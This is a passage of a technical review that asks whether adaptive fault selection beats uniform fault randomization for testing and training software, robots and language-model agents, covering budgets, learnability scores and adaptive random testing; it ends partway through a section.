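# Does adaptive fault selection beat uniform fault randomization? The evidence from software testing, reinforcement learning, robotics and language-model agents

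## What is being compared?

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately causing faults in a program's surroundings to see how the program responds. Engineers first used it to imitate hardware and input/output errors in processors and memory, and later applied it to software that runs across many machines. They did so for largely the same reason in both cases, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language models that pass messages to each other.

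Researchers now also inject faults into the surroundings of agents. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another. Examples include a simulated robot on rough ground, a player in a maze, and a language model that calls tools such as a flight search or a calendar. Anyone who tests or trains an agent this way must decide which fault to inject next. The simplest method is to draw one at random from a list. Choosing faults based on where the agent has been failing may work better, but it requires extra runs. Software testers, roboticists and people who train language models have tried both methods, and their results do not fully agree.

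### Faults and the fault space

A fault here is any deliberate change to the environment of an agent or program that may make it fail, such as a timeout, a truncated tool result or a slippery floor. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a test suite for language-model agents, describes a fault by the probability of injecting it, its effect on the tool's response, and whether a retry can succeed. The last property matters because retrying can get past a slow server but not a suspended account.

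A fault also has to reach the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into multi-step tasks and remarks that a fault on a tool the agent never calls "is not a fault at all". Timeouts took effect in 99% of the runs meant to contain them, but removing a tool took effect in only 71%, because the agent had to call that particular tool.

The fault space is the set of all faults that someone could inject, counted over type, severity, place and combination. Suppose an agent arranges a business trip in 20 steps, with one tool call at each step. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic set of six runtime errors: a timeout, a rate-limit error, an authorization error, an internal server error, a garbled reply, and an error for a parameter that is no longer valid. Six kinds of error at 20 steps make 120 possible single faults.

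If two faults can occur in the same run, there are 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 possible pairs. In 300 of these, both faults hit the same call, and it isn't clear what a combination such as a timeout plus a refusal would mean. Excluding those 300 leaves 6,840. There are 280,840 possible triples. These counts leave out differences in severity. Kraishan's corrupted tool results, for example, shift a number by 20 to 60 percent.

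Software testers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *Fast black-box testing of system recovery code* (2012) describes a choice between random injection, which covers the fault space poorly, and systematic injection, which takes very long to cover it. *FaultFuzz*, a tool for testing distributed systems, addresses the same problem for combinations of faults.

### Choosing the next fault

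Uniform randomization draws each fault at random from a fixed distribution, usually with equal weights. Roboticists call it domain randomization. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the standard method, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each simulator parameter, draws every parameter uniformly between its limits at the start of each run, and trains on the resulting environment. For the trip agent, each of the 120 faults would have a 1/120 chance of being drawn.

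Uniform randomization in the broad sense does not require equal weights. Gupta gives each fault type its own probability, but the method still counts because the distribution never responds to the agent's performance. It also matters whether a method draws faults per run or per step, because a per-step rate exposes longer tasks to more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate at every eligible tool step. At 10% per step, a 4-step task has about a 34% chance of at least one fault, and the 20-step trip has about an 88% chance.

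A fixed schedule changes the mix or severity of faults over training according to a plan written beforehand, regardless of the agent's results. This is the simplest form of a curriculum, an ordering of training material, typically from easy to hard. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives the example of ordering navigation tasks by distance to the goal, and points out that such a measure of difficulty requires knowledge of the domain. For the trip agent, it is hard to say in advance whether an invalid parameter at step 3 is worse than a refusal at step 17.

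Adaptive selection chooses the next fault or environment from measurements of how the current agent or program has behaved so far. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as using the model's performance as feedback to update the training distribution. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), for example, OpenAI began with no randomization and widened the randomization ranges as the agent progressed. Adaptive selection can also be used on programs that don't learn, as in *FaultFuzz*, which chooses faults based on which parts of the program's code a test has exercised.

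Fixed schedules are the most useful control, though they are easy to overlook. OpenAI compared its widening ranges with runs at constant levels of randomization. Any advantage could come from the widening itself, which a fixed schedule could also provide, or from adjusting it to the agent's performance. *Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes its curriculum, which advances according to a walking robot's performance, from the fixed schedules used in other work.

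### Finding failures and training against them

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. One run through the task is a rollout. The total reward from a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as one maze. A fault setting is also a level, such as "the business trip, with a timeout at step 7".

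People inject faults either to find failures in a finished system or to train a system to survive faults. Gupta did the first, testing agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 1,280 runs without changing either model. Zhou and colleagues did both. They tested 21 models against 22 types of disturbance, then trained a small model on data disturbed in 16 of those ways, drawn uniformly.

A selection method can be good for testing and useless for training, or the reverse. Suppose an authorization error at step 12 of the trip always defeats the agent. A tester has made a discovery and needs only one or two rollouts to establish it. The same fault may be useless for training, because if every rollout ends in the same failure with the same reward, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) notes that methods which pick levels to minimize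 the agent's reward often end up with levels that no agent could solve. Training needs informative faults, meaning those the current agent survives only some of the time. A method that selects only those faults would miss the error at step 12, which is the one the tester most wanted to find.

Measurements also stay valid for longer in software testing than in training. A finished program doesn't change, so a tester who has established that it survives a given fault doesn't need to test that fault again. An agent in training changes with every update and can forget as well as learn, so a success rate from a thousand updates ago may no longer be accurate. A good result in software testing is therefore weak evidence about training.

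### Average and worst-case success

A simple score for an agent under faults is its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Because this measure averages over tasks, it can hide rare, severe failures. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

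Two versions of the trip agent could both average 95% success. Version A always survives 114 of the 120 faults and never survives the other six, while version B survives each fault 95% of the time. Worst-case success is the success rate on a given fraction of levels, here faults, where the agent does worst. On their worst 5%, or six faults, A scores 0% and B scores 95%. If training then teaches A to survive those six faults every time, its average rises by five percentage points and its worst-case score by 100.

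Measuring an agent's worst case takes a second set of runs, because it can do badly on a level by chance. Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and pick out the levels with the lowest success rates. They then run the agent on those levels again and report only the second set of results. Without the second set, Version B, with ten runs per fault, would show a success rate near 80% on its apparent worst six faults, although its true rate is 95% on every fault.

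The choice of score affects the comparison. An average over all faults favors uniform randomization, which trains on exactly the distribution being measured, while adaptive selection deliberately trains on a different one. In one of Rutherford and colleagues' domains, a simulated robot that must drive to a goal, the methods scored about the same over all levels but differed on the worst ones.

### What counts as the same budget

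A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, and there are at least three ways to measure it: environment steps (actions the agent takes), training updates (adjustments to its parameters), and wall-clock time on a given machine. The choice hardly matters for uniform randomization, because every step it takes feeds an update. Many adaptive methods also take steps only to score levels, so budgets that are equal by one measure can be unequal by another.

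Research on unsupervised environment design, in which reinforcement-learning methods automatically choose training levels to produce a robust agent, has sometimes compared methods that used different numbers of environment steps. In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) fixed the budget at 245,760,000 steps, or 30,000 updates on 256 steps from each of 32 parallel environments. They found that earlier code ran PAIRED for twice its stated budget because it didn't count the steps taken by the method's second agent, which is trained to estimate regret (how far the first agent falls short of the best achievable return). ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing old ones, also exceeded its budget. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, trained every method for 30,000 updates on a walking task, which took between 1 and 2 billion steps depending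 on the method.

When Coward and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, they found uniform randomization competitive with the adaptive methods on mazes, contrary to the earlier literature. They had also changed how uniform randomization handles unfinished rollouts, so equalizing the steps may explain only part of the reversal.

Measuring training by updates or hours can favor adaptive selection by a surprising amount. Rutherford and colleagues propose Sampling for Learnability, which periodically runs the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those it solves about half the time. They gave this method and uniform randomization the same number of updates on Minigrid, a maze benchmark. The step counts below follow from the settings they list.

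| Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues | Uniform randomization | Sampling for Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Steps used for training | 295 million | 295 million |
| Steps used only to score levels | 0 | 2.25 billion |
| Wall-clock time | 28 min 11 s | 28 min 32 s |

The two methods used the same number of updates and took the same time to within about 1%, but the adaptive method used more than eight times as many environment steps. Its scoring steps added little time because the simulator runs up to 25,000 mazes in parallel on one graphics processor and computes no gradients for them. On the robot-driving task, however, an adaptive method took twice as many steps as plain uniform randomization for the same number of updates, and it also took about twice as long, 84 minutes against 42.

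*PACE* (2026) still compares methods after the same number of updates, and it lists 245 million steps on mazes for each of its five methods. One of the five runs the agent on random levels to score them, without training on them, so its figure can be correct only if those runs are left out of the step count or counted as updates.

The argument that scoring runs can be left out of the count because the simulator is fast mostly doesn't apply to language-model agents. A rollout of the 20-step trip takes about twenty calls to a large model whether or not anyone trains on the result, so scoring runs take time and money. Comparisons on such agents should probably count every rollout.

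Suppose the trip agent has mastered 100 of its 120 faults. Uniform randomization still sends five of every six rollouts to those 100, where the agent always succeeds and training has almost nothing to correct. An adaptive chooser could send every rollout to the other 20, if it knew which they were. Defenders of uniform randomization expect that finding them would use up the rollouts saved. Running each fault ten times takes 1,200 rollouts, and an estimated success rate near one half would still have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Kraishan found that even without faults, two runs of the same task by a language-model agent ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The measurements also have to be repeated as the agent changes. Testing all 7,140 pairs of faults ten times each would take 71,400 rollouts before training began. Adaptive selection comes out ahead only if it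 saves more rollouts than it spends on measurement.

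## How much could adaptive selection gain in principle?

Adaptive selection can recover only what uniform randomization wastes, so an estimate of that waste gives an upper bound on the gain. The estimate differs between testing and training.

### Finding a failure by random draws

Let r be the failure rate, the share of the fault space on which the agent fails. Each random draw finds a failure with probability r, so the first failure takes 1/r draws on average. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% after about 3/r draws.

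Suppose only one of the trip agent's 120 single faults makes it fail. Random drawing then needs 120 runs on average to find that fault, and 358 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. If the agent handles each fault on its own and fails on only one of the 7,140 pairs, random drawing needs 7,140 runs on average and about 21,400 for a 95% chance. At twenty model calls per run, 21,400 runs take more than 400,000 calls.

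Many of these runs repeat a fault already tried. A tester who goes through the 120 faults in shuffled order, without repeats, needs about 60 runs on average and never more than 120. This isn't adaptive selection, because the order ignores the results, but no adaptive method can beat it if the bad fault is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. In that case, surviving one fault gives no hint about which remaining fault is the bad one. An adaptive tester gains when failures come in groups. For example, an agent that mishandles a timeout at step 7 probably mishandles one at step 8 too. Software-testing researchers have published a limit on how many runs even that kind of knowledge can save.

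Crossing each fault off a list after one run is reliable only if the agent behaves the same way every time. If the bad fault makes the agent fail in only half of its runs, one pass through the list misses it half the time, and drawing faults at random takes about 718 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

Random draws also let a tester bound the failure rate. After 358 draws without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 120. An adaptive search favors some faults over others, so the tester can't estimate the failure rate from its raw count of failures.

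### A break-even rule for training

The following rule is this report's own simplification, not a published result. Suppose a share f of randomly drawn faults is informative, and the agent learns only from rollouts on informative faults. Under uniform randomization, a share f of the budget is useful. An adaptive method uses a share s of the budget to score faults, and each remaining rollout has probability h of using an informative fault. Its useful share is (1 − s)h, so it beats uniform randomization only when (1 − s)h exceeds f.

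| f | h | s | (1 − s)h | Useful rollouts, relative to uniform randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.3 times |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7.5 times |

In the top row, the adaptive method picks better faults than chance but still produces a fifth fewer useful rollouts than uniform selection. It would beat uniform selection only if scoring took less than a sixth of the budget. With f at 0.3, the same method gains about a third. The bottom row has by far the largest gain, even though it has the lowest hit rate and spends the largest share of its budget on scoring.

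Since h can't exceed 1, the gain can't exceed 1/f. When half of all random faults are informative, even a perfect selector with no scoring overhead only doubles the useful rollouts. For the trip agent that has mastered 100 of its 120 faults, the maximum gain is sixfold. During training, f is small when the agent fails at nearly everything, larger in the middle, and small again once few weaknesses remain, so the same method could do worse than uniform randomization in the middle of a run and better near the end.

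*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) gives a similar rule for supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. Its method scores a large batch of B examples and trains on a small batch of b chosen from them. Let τ be the factor by which a random batch would have to grow to reduce the noise in the update as much as the chosen batch does. If scoring an example takes a third as much computation as training on it, the method is sure to save time when B + 3b < 3τb. Scoring five candidates for every example used therefore saves time if τ is above about 2.7. The method samples uniformly unless it predicts a gain, which seems a sensible precaution for fault selection too.

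The scoring share, s, depends heavily on whether the trainer can reuse the scoring runs. In *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers each math question four to eight times, and the method drops the question if the answers are all right or all wrong. For the other questions, the model then completes the full set of answers, and the early answers count toward training. Suppose a full set is 16 answers, screening takes four, and half the questions pass. For each accepted question, the model produces 16 useful answers and wastes four on a rejected question, so s is 4/20, or 0.2. If the method discarded all the screening answers, s would be 8/24, or a third. Since September 2025 the paper has carried a notice that its results and conclusions may change, but this calculation doesn't depend on them.

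### Why p(1 − p) measures informativeness

Real faults vary in how informative they are, but the rule so far treats each one as either informative or useless. The usual measure of informativeness is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the fault.

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive the expected learning progress from a very small learning problem. For example, suppose an agent can respond to a timeout by retrying, which always works, or giving up, which never does. It retries with probability p, so p is also its success rate. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the agent only after a success, because only successes are rewarded here. The change is proportional to 1 − p, because an agent that already retries almost every time has little left to adjust. Since successes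 occur with probability p, the expected progress per rollout is 2ηp(1 − p), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

Progress is greatest at p = 0.5, where learnability, p(1 − p), is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Rutherford and colleagues, who use this score in Sampling for Learnability, interpret p as the chance of a successful experience and 1 − p as the room for improvement. They also point out that p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

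The peak at one half depends on the assumption that the agent learns nothing from failures. Tzannetos and colleagues also analyze a model in which the agent learns from failures, but less than from successes. In that model, the peak is at p = 1/3 if the agent learns a quarter as much from a failure as from a success. If it learns half as much, the hardest faults are the best ones to train on. How much an agent learns from failure depends on the training algorithm and on how detailed the reward is.

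A similar result holds for language-model training. GRPO, a common algorithm, runs the model several times on one question and adjusts it according to how each answer's reward compares with the group's. If every answer gets the same reward, the model doesn't change. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the chance of that as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G answers. With 16 answers it is about 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. They also show that the size of the update is at most proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). By that measure, a fault at p = 0.1 is worth up to 60% as much as one at p = 0.5, compared with 36% under learnability.

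So the exact curve is open to dispute. *LearnAlign* (2025) overstates the case in calling p(1 − p) the unique smooth, symmetric, single-peaked function that fits the requirements, since its square has the same general shape. The experiments suggest that the ends of the curve, where the success rate is near 0 or 1, matter most. When Tzannetos and colleagues favored the tasks with the lowest success rates, the agent scored about 0.01 in both environments where they report the comparison, against 0.36 and 0.64 for uniform sampling. Rutherford and colleagues gave every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 the same score. This did worse than p(1 − p) but beat the earlier adaptive methods on both tasks where they tried it, which is some support for sorting faults into just two kinds.

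A finer version of the break-even rule replaces f with the average learnability of random faults and h with that of selected faults. Rutherford and colleagues measured 0.01 for random levels and 0.22 for selected ones. If those averages held on Minigrid, the gain would depend mostly on whether it is measured per environment step or per second. Scoring took 88% of all environment steps there, and half the training levels were still random draws, so the useful share per step is only about 1.3 times that of uniform randomization. Because 0.01 is a rounded figure, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.6 times. Scoring took only about 6% of the time, so the same calculation per second gives a gain of about 11 times.

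### How noisy is a measured success rate?

A tester or trainer has to estimate p from a handful of rollouts. After n rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

| Rollouts per fault | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Chance of a perfect record at p = 0.9 | Rollouts to score 120 faults | Rollouts to score 7,140 pairs |
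|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 66% | 480 | 28,560 |
| 16 | 12.5 points | 19% | 1,920 | 114,240 |
| 64 | 6.25 points | 0.1% | 7,680 | 456,960 |

Four rollouts per fault give only five possible success rates, and about two thirds of the faults that the agent survives 90% of the time will show no failures. Four rollouts may still be enough for a rough screen. Suppose 20 of the 120 single faults are informative, with p = 0.5, and the agent survives each of the others 99% of the time. If the method keeps every fault with at least one success and one failure in four rollouts, it keeps about 18 informative faults and four others, a hit rate of 0.82.

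When informative faults are rare, the possible gain is larger, but the same screen does much worse. If 2% of the 7,140 pairs are informative, the method keeps about 125 of them, along with 276 false alarms from the far larger group of mastered pairs, so the hit rate falls to 0.31. Running 16 rollouts per pair and keeping only pairs with 4 to 12 successes removes nearly all the false alarms, but scoring then takes four times as many rollouts.

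Another approach, which takes less compute, is to predict p without running the agent. Tzannetos and colleagues tried this with the agent's value network, the part trained to predict the agent's own return. On a task of steering a point through a gate, after a million training steps, their version that measured success rates by rollouts scored 0.84, the value-network version scored 0.71, and uniform sampling scored 0.36. The rollout version needed 17.4 million steps in all, while the value-network version needed no steps beyond training. When they cut the rollout version's total to 4 million steps, it also scored 0.71, so its 3 million scoring steps gave no improvement over the value network. All of these scores have wide confidence intervals, of 0.14 to 0.19 either way. On a second task, rearranging markers on a grid, the value-network version scored 0.71 and uniform sampling scored 0.64,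 with overlapping intervals.

Mahrooghi and colleagues train a separate small model to predict from a question's text how variable the answers will be. The model occupies one of their eight graphics processors, so s, measured in hardware, is 0.125. For faults, a similar model would have to predict from the task and the planned fault how often the agent will survive.

### What the rule leaves out

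The rule treats every informative rollout as equally valuable, although repetition has diminishing returns. If the method in the pair example uses half its budget on scoring, it has 28,560 rollouts left for the 401 pairs it kept, or about 71 each. The agent may well master an informative pair long before its 71st attempt, and the remaining attempts would then be as useless as the ones the method was meant to avoid. A large saving in training steps can also come with only a small gain in final score. On a set of more than three million math problems, Mahrooghi and colleagues' five models matched the final accuracy of ordinary training in 28% to 64% fewer steps, but by the end of the run they led by only 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

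Forgetting also reduces the potential gain from adaptive selection. The rollouts that uniform randomization uses on mastered faults have some value if they help the agent retain its skills, and they show when performance on those faults has declined. Rechecking those faults raises s for an adaptive method.

A method that trains on what it scores highly can also lose coverage of the rest of the fault space. Mahrooghi and colleagues guard against this by picking one question in five at random. In their test, accuracy was 44.6% with this precaution and 44.3% without it, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. But they measured average accuracy, which could hide a small group of neglected questions.

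The theory behind p(1 − p) also assumes that practice on one task does not affect performance on any other, which is unlikely to hold for faults. An agent that learns to retry after a timeout at step 7 has probably learned most of what it needs at step 8, so the fault space may be effectively much smaller than 7,140 pairs. That helps uniform randomization, because many different draws then train the same skill.

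Finally, some faults are impossible to survive. Learnability correctly scores these zero, because p = 0. When Rutherford and colleagues ranked levels by failure rate instead, the ranking worked well only when they excluded unsolvable levels. But learnability also gives zero to a fault that the agent could learn to survive and hasn't yet. Zhang and colleagues had two models attempt 1,000 math questions 50 times each. One model never solved 34% of the questions, and the other never solved 26%. Fifty failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

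Faults whose outcomes depend partly on luck cause more trouble. Suppose a broken booking service recovers half the time whatever the agent does, and the agent already responds as well as possible. Its success rate stays at 0.5, so its learnability stays at the maximum, and the method keeps sending rollouts to a fault the agent can't learn any more from. Tzannetos and colleagues' full formula, p(p* − p), would score this fault zero, because p*, the best success rate any agent could achieve, is also 0.5. Since p* is rarely known, they set it to 1 in their experiments, but warn that this can be a poor choice when the best achievable rates are low. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes. Language-model agents often don't meet that condition, as Kraishan's repeated runs without faults showed.

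## Does spreading out test cases find software failures faster than random testing?

A tester who knows that failures come in groups can do better than drawing inputs uniformly at random. Adaptive random testing uses this knowledge by drawing a program's inputs at random but keeping them far apart from one another. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traced the idea to 2001 and reviewed 140 papers on it published by the end of 2017. Here the tester picks an input to a program, such as a pair of numbers, to try to expose a bug already in the code, but the problem is otherwise the same as with the trip agent's faults.

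### Why spread the tests out?

Bugs in numerical programs tend to make neighboring inputs fail together. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites a 1993 study of control functions for nuclear reactors, in which virtually every bug caused failures in one connected region of inputs. The paper describes three shapes that failing inputs can form: a compact block, a long thin strip, or scattered points.

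*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives the example of a program that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 10. One line mistakenly checks whether x + y is greater than 3 instead of 4. The program fails only when the sum is above 3 and at most 4, which is a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the square of possible inputs. Suppose the tester tries (2.2, 2.2) and the program passes. Trying (2.1, 2.1) next would be a poor choice, because an input so close to a passing one will probably pass too.

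Spacing tests by distance does not help find a bug when the inputs that trigger it are scattered. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that fails only when both inputs are multiples of 4.

### How the standard algorithm works

The 2004 paper sets out the version that most later work starts from, the fixed-size-candidate-set algorithm:

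1. Run one random input.
2. If it passes, draw k random candidates, usually ten.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already run.
4. Run the candidate for which that distance is largest, and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the program fails.

Suppose the program with the faulty sum has passed on (2.2, 2.2) and (8, 7), and the tester draws three candidates.

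| Candidate | Distance to (2.2, 2.2) | Distance to (8, 7) | Distance to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2.1) | 0.14 | 7.67 | 0.14 |
| (3.5, 0.2) | 2.39 | 8.15 | 2.39 |
| (1, 9) | 6.91 | 7.28 | 6.91 |

The algorithm runs (1, 9), which passes because its sum is 10. It discards (3.5, 0.2), which has a sum of 3.7 and would have exposed the bug. Spreading tests out can shorten the search on average, but any single choice can still be worse than a random one.

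Choosing the next test from k candidates after n tests takes kn distance calculations, so a run of n tests takes kn(n − 1)/2 in total. With ten candidates, that is 49,500 calculations for 100 tests, about 5 million for 1,000 and about 500 million for 10,000, while random testing needs none.

Despite its name, the algorithm makes almost no use of the program's behavior. It stops at the first failure, so every earlier test has passed, and it chooses each new test based only on where the earlier ones lie. The tester could therefore write out the whole sequence before running the program. This makes the algorithm more like working through the trip agent's 120 faults in shuffled order than like adaptive selection. Experiments with it measure the value of spacing tests out, so they are only indirect evidence about methods that respond to an agent's results.

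### What the early experiments found

Testers usually score these methods by the F-measure, the average number of tests needed to reach the first failure. Another measure, the P-measure, is the chance that a fixed set of tests includes at least one failure. The strip bug has a failure rate of 3.5%, so uniform random testing has an F-measure of about 29 and a P-measure of 30% for a set of ten tests.

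The number of tests to the first failure varies widely from one search to the next. Chen, Kuo and Merkel showed in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that under random testing with replacement, this number follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean. A fair comparison therefore takes many searches. Chen, Leung and Mak calculated that they needed between 1,438 and 1,650 searches per program to estimate the F-measure to within 5%, and they ran 3,000.

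Adaptive random testing needed fewer test cases on average to find the first failure (a lower F-measure) than random testing on all 12 published numerical programs tested. The programs had 30 to 200 statements, and the researchers had inserted errors into them.

| Number of inputs | Reduction in F-measure, by program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42%, 42%, 44%, 45%, 45% |
| 2 | 42%, 11%, 1% |
| 3 | 34%, 2% |
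| 4 | 48%, 52% |

The confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped on the two programs with the smallest gains. The number of inputs doesn't explain the differences in gain, since the gains were largest on the two programs with four inputs. The shape of the failing region might explain them, but the paper lists the types of error inserted, not the shapes they produced.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that simulations with failure regions of various shapes and sizes were consistent with these results. But Chen, Kuo and Merkel found that in the worst case, the method's results were distributed much like those of random testing.

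Later simulations covered a narrow range of conditions. Of the 73 simulation papers on numeric inputs that Huang, Sun and colleagues examined, 96% included programs with two inputs, but each number of inputs above four appeared in at most 5%. Of the 69 that specified a shape for the failing region, 93% used a square and 43% a strip. The method was designed to find compact regions such as squares, so averages over these papers probably overstate how well it works.

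### The most that spacing can save

Researchers tried several quite different ways of spreading tests, and the best improvement was always around 50%. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) showed that little further improvement is possible.

Their argument assumes that the tester knows more than any real tester does. The program has one connected failing region, and the tester knows its size, shape and orientation but nothing about its location. The tester should therefore treat every location as equally likely. The best strategy is then to lay out a regular grid of tests, spaced so that at least one must fall in the region, and run them in any order.

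Suppose a program takes one number between 0 and 1 and fails on an interval whose length, 0.01, is known but whose location is not. Testing 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, 100 tests in all, is certain to hit the interval. It takes about 50 tests on average, whereas random draws take 100. No strategy with the same knowledge can bring the F-measure, the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure, below half that of random testing with replacement. Chen, Kuo and colleagues add that the result also holds for several connected regions.

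This is the same halving that the trip agent's tester gets by going through 120 faults in shuffled order, and both come from never testing the same place twice. *Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing* (2006) examined whether the method's advantage comes from spacing tests evenly or merely from producing fewer duplicates.

The bound also limits how long a tester can usefully spend choosing tests, because halving the number of tests saves time only if choosing a test takes less time, on average, than running one. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, proved a more general result of this kind. They showed that if a random test takes one unit of time and a systematically chosen test takes c units, random testing is better on average when c exceeds a certain value. This holds both for reaching a given confidence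 that the program is correct and for finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time.

The bound doesn't apply to a tester who has some information about where the failures are. Searches guided by an agent's own failures use that information, so they could in principle cut the number of tests by more than half.

### Arcuri and Briand's objection

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran what was then the largest experiment on the method. They made 3,727 faulty versions of existing programs by systematically introducing small errors (mutation), and used nearly ten trillion test cases. They concluded that the time needed to calculate distances between test cases probably makes the method impractical in most situations.

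Their best-known example is a program that classifies triangles from the lengths of the three sides. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) summarizes the result for a version that fails on about 1 input in 66,000. Random testing found the failure in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, nearly 280,000 times as long. The number of tests the two methods needed did not differ significantly, so adaptive random testing would not have been the better method on that program even if its distance calculations took no time.

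Arcuri and Briand also objected that earlier work relied on simulations or on case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. The 12 programs in the 2004 study had failure rates between 1 in 550 and 1 in 3,000 inputs. Most later simulations did not use much lower rates. In the survey by Huang, Sun and colleagues, more than half of the 70 simulation papers that modeled failures had a lowest failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and only one reached 1 in 100,000.

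Experiments with high failure rates understate how much computation selection can require, because the search ends before there are many earlier tests to compare with. Testers also least need a faster method when failures are common. Chen, Leung and Mak claimed that their method improved on random testing without significant overhead, although they noted that the computation needed for selection grows as kn².

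Results on the P-measure were only slightly more favorable to adaptive random testing. With sets of 15 to 50 tests, it was significantly more likely to find a failure than random testing, but the chance was still very low. For example, if 1 input in 66,000 causes a failure, 50 random tests have a 0.08% chance of finding one, and doubling that chance would raise it to only 0.15%.

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied for one of the groups Arcuri and Briand had criticized. His group's ARTOO extended the method to object-oriented programs by defining a distance between objects. It usually needed far fewer tests than random testing to find the first bug but took about 1.6 times as long. Meyer noted that the ARTOO paper had reported this in bold type, and he conceded the main point, that total time is what counts.

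But he rejected the use of artificial bugs. In his view, mutation mostly produces typing mistakes that a compiler or a simple test would catch, while the bugs that matter come from errors in the programmer's reasoning. This criticism also applies to much of the evidence for adaptive random testing. By the end of 2017, according to Huang, Sun and colleagues, more than 55 studies had used artificial bugs and only 12 had found real ones. The field was also slow to take up the point about time. In the same survey, 73% of the papers with experiments reported the F-measure, and about 8% reported the time to the first failure.

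### Cheaper ways to choose

Much of the later work has tried to make selection faster. One approach ignores some of the earlier tests, which saves time but discards information. Another stores earlier tests in a search tree, so the algorithm can find a candidate's nearest neighbor without checking every test. Trees are less useful when a program has many inputs, and in the worst case the search still visits every test.

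Restricted random testing draws an exclusion zone around each earlier test and runs the first random candidate that falls outside all the zones. The zones shrink as tests accumulate. This method still depends on finding nearest neighbors. Partitioning methods avoid most distance calculations by dividing the input space into parts and spreading the tests among them. In *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, Merkel (2005) proposed two partitioning methods and a third method that takes its tests from quasi-random sequences, which use formulas to fill a space evenly.

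Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, search for an approximate nearest neighbor instead of the exact one. Their method assigns each test to a bucket, using a formula that tends to put nearby points together, and compares a candidate only with the tests in the matching buckets. In simulations and on more than 30 real programs, it found failures with about as many tests as the original algorithm and much less computation, especially when programs had many inputs. They compared it with the original algorithm and its faster variants, though, so the results don't show whether it finds failures in less time than random testing.

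Biagiola and colleagues removed the pairwise comparisons. Their method treats each input as a string and keeps a count, across all tests so far, of Q-grams, which are sequences of Q consecutive symbols. Suppose the earlier tests are "aba", "abb" and "bc". With Q set to 2, "ab" has occurred twice, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. The method adds each candidate's Q-grams to these counts and computes the entropy of the result, which is higher when there are more distinct Q-grams and their counts are more even. Adding "abc" gives an entropy of 1.84, while adding "aab" gives 2.13 because it introduces "aa", so the method would select "aab" as the next test. Each candidate needs one entropy calculation however many tests came before, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of tests.

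One experiment used a faulty palindrome-recognition program with an adjustable failure rate. Because the program takes about 1.8 microseconds per run, a repeat of the experiment added an artificial delay of 10 milliseconds.

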